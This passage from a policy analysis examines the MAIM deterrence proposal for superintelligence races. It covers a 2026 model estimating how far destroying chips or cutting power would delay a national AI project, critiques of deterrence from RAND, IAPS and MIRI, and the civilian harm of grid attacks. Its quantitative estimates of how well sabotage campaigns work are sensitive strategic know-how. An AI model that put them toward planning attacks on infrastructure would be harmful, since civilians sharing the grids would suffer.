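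### What destroying the chips would achieve

Idling chips is milder than destroying them, so it helps to know how much even destruction would delay a project. A 2026 model estimated that delay for the United States and China.

The model sets a target for the effective compute that a project needs to reach a given level of AI. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so a method that halves the calculations needed for the same result counts the same as doubling the hardware. The model projects each country's stock of chips and assumes that more computing power speeds up the research that improves algorithms. It then removes some of the chips on a chosen date and calculates how much later the project reaches its target. The author varied the share of chips destroyed, whether the attacker also struck the chip supply chain, whether the strikes continued, and whether the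 victim gave its surviving chips to the leading company.

Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's computing power in one round had very little effect on the date, because most of the chips that will matter do not exist yet. For example, a country might have 100 units of computing power, double its stock every year, and lose 90 units in an attack. If the factories keep delivering, 100 new units arrive over the next year, and the country has 110 where it would have had 200, which puts it about ten months behind schedule. Another 200 units arrive in the second year, which leaves it with 310 instead of 400, and the delay shrinks to a little over four months.

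Strikes on the chip supply chain produced peak delays almost ten times as long, because they stopped future chips from arriving. But they worked best early, when there would be little evidence of danger to justify them. By the time AI looked threatening, most of the chips the project needed would already be installed. Combining the two kinds of attack kept them useful for longer. The most effective combination was a permanent campaign that destroyed 90 percent of existing chips and then 90 percent of new ones each month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

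Concentrating the surviving chips reduced these delays a great deal. In the model, a government under attack can give nine-tenths of the remaining chips, and of all chips built later, to its leading company, which uses them all for research. If the leading company in the imagined country held 20 of the 100 units before the attack, and customers used 37 percent of those (the model's starting figure), it had about 13 units for research. After the attack, it would get 9 of the 10 surviving units. A year later it would have 99, compared with the 25 it would have had for research if nobody had attacked. Both year-later figures assume that the new chips have somewhere to go and enough power, and a worried government might have taken over the chips even without an attack. Still, in the model, concentration almost cancelled out the combined attack on chips and supply chain. Some weaker attacks on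 the supply chain even left the leading company better off.

These results depend on the assumptions that AI increasingly automates its own development and that the victim keeps paying for new data centres. The author concedes that investors and insurers might be scared off. If they were, the delays would be longer unless the government stepped in.

Idling destroys nothing, so it can delay a project only by roughly as long as its chips stand idle, plus the time to restart. Three months without power would delay it by about three months at most, and by less if some of its chips were on another grid. New chips would keep arriving during the outage and would be ready when the power came back.

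A long national power shortage resembles the model's most effective scenario in that it keeps new data centres from starting up. This matters only if the shortage lasts, and in nearly every campaign the attackers could prolong it only by striking again. Governments can also concentrate electricity, as they can chips. If a country had ten 1 GW campuses and enough power left for three, it could switch off seven and give the other three to its leading project. If that project had been using two campuses before the attack, it would then have one more than before.

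### Whether the threat would deter

MAIM depends on states fearing sabotage enough to hold back. The RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) argued that they would not. Mazarr, who co-wrote the commentary, restates its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The objections are that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too uncertain to justify starting a war, and that governments would have no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and the commentary warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

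Attacking a large grid such as Iran's or China's, instead of the campuses themselves, would still leave an attacker with a long list of targets. One power system feeds many campuses, but grids of this size also have a great many plants and substations.

The commentary also argued that a state loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by being attacked, since it loses the programme either way, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. This objection is stronger against power cuts than against missiles, because a power cut delays the project by some months, while giving it up ends it for good.

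Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tried to put numbers on the question for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Delaney, who also advised on the 2026 model, breaks MAIM into three claims and takes China as the state that feels threatened:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 percent likely).
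2. China would then sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 25 percent. Delaney treats them as largely independent, though according to the review, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to fight back.

The six-month threshold is useful for judging attacks on power. At the 12.5 percent loss of running time in the table's first Serbian row, a campaign would have to last four years for a campus to lose six months of running time. At the Korean rate of 74 percent, it would have to last about eight months. Neither campaign looks like the limited, deniable sabotage at the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder. Delaney ranks missile strikes on data centres and grid infrastructure fourth of six in severity, above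 the assassination of researchers and just below the use of nuclear weapons.

Other critics doubt the earlier steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot reliably tell how far a rival has got. It would also be hard to tell from outside whether a power cut had stopped training at a campus with its own turbines. In 1991 American officers took days to work out how much of Iraq's grid was off, even though they controlled the air.

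*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Among them, the deterring state must be credibly able and credibly willing to carry out its threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain. A threat to the power supply is weak on the last condition, because a state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will not give it up to avoid a few weeks without power.

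Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. It works by pre-emption, so it does not need reliable retaliation, and it can be useful even if it never stops a determined state. A rival that wanted to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less money for research. The rival would also learn from each act of sabotage how seriously others took the matter, which would make a miscalculation less likely. They think that fully automated AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. In their view, most complaints about escalation are complaints about the race itself, which would be dangerous with or without MAIM.

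Short, reversible blackouts fit this reply better than they fit the idea of stopping a project. NATO meant its first filament attack partly as a message, but Milosevic held out for another month, which is not an encouraging precedent for MAIM. If the other side can repair the damage in four hours, the warning may persuade it that it has little to fear.

Mazarr, writing for RAND, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each disperse, defend and duplicate its AI infrastructure so that a first strike could not succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, recommends greater resilience for similar reasons. But under the MAIM proposal, states would avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals might read as a drastic escalation. The gas plants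 that companies build to avoid waiting for a grid connection would also let a campus run through an attack on the grid, so a rival would have no good way to tell a commercial decision from preparation for a race.

### Civilians on the same grid

The order in which customers lose power determines whether an attack idles the campus and how much it harms everyone else. The invented country from the earlier example needs 10 GW, including 2 GW for hospitals, waterworks and similar users and 1 GW for an AI campus. If the government cuts off the campus first, an attacker can idle it by removing 1 GW of supply, and nobody else loses power. If the government protects the campus along with the hospitals and similar users, the attacker has to remove more than 7 GW before the government must choose between them and the campus. By then, every unprotected customer would have no electricity.

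A state that valued its AI project enough to frighten its rivals would presumably protect the campus's power supply. Threatening to idle the campus through a general power shortage therefore means threatening to black out the population first. In Iraq in 1991 and Ukraine in 2026, blackouts left people with untreated water and unheated flats. Carrying out the threat would also expose the commanders to the charge that brought the International Criminal Court's warrants against four senior Russians, that the harm to civilians was excessive even where the target was lawful.

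Damage confined to the network around a campus would affect fewer people, though nearby homes and hospitals would often depend on the same equipment. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an unrestrained race should want data centres in remote places, away from critical civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people. A remote location does little to protect civilians if the campus shares the public grid with them. A campus that runs on its own power plant avoids this problem, but an attack on the public grid would not stop it.

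Attacks on power systems carry a greater risk of escalation than most other kinds of sabotage. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is so bound up with economic and military power that an attack might look more aggressive than the attacker intended, and a national grid is even more bound up with both. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They cite this as proof that a vague threat can deter, since nobody has tested it. A state that blacked out the grid to stop an American AI project might therefore cross a line that Washington has already tied to nuclear retaliation.
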